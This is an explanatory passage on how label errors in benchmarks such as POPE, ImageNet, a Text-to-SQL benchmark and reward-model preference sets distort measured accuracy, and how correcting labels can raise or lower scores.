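When models are this accurate, label errors can also make up most of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) is a method for making multimodal models faster and more reliable. Among the POPE questions it settled after a single view of the image, 234 answers were wrong under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these answers were right, 41 were on ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong. SpecLook was the most accurate method in its comparison under both sets of labels.

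Models can also learn a dataset's errors from its training split. This probably explains why correcting ImageNet's labels raised multimodal models' scores much more than those of models trained on ImageNet, which gained at most 1.2 points in the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues.

Correcting labels can raise or lower a system's score. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, a 2026 audit of a text benchmark for writing database queries, scored 16 systems before and after correcting the labels. Twelve scores rose, one from 62% to 81%, and four fell, one from 56% to 52%. On average, a system gained about 16 items and lost eight that the old labels had wrongly counted as correct.

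Scoring each model on the mislabelled items alone is a direct way to look for this kind of advantage. Land and Bikel did this for six reward models, which rate other models' answers. On benchmarks of preferred answers, Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the labels flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because its training data are not public.
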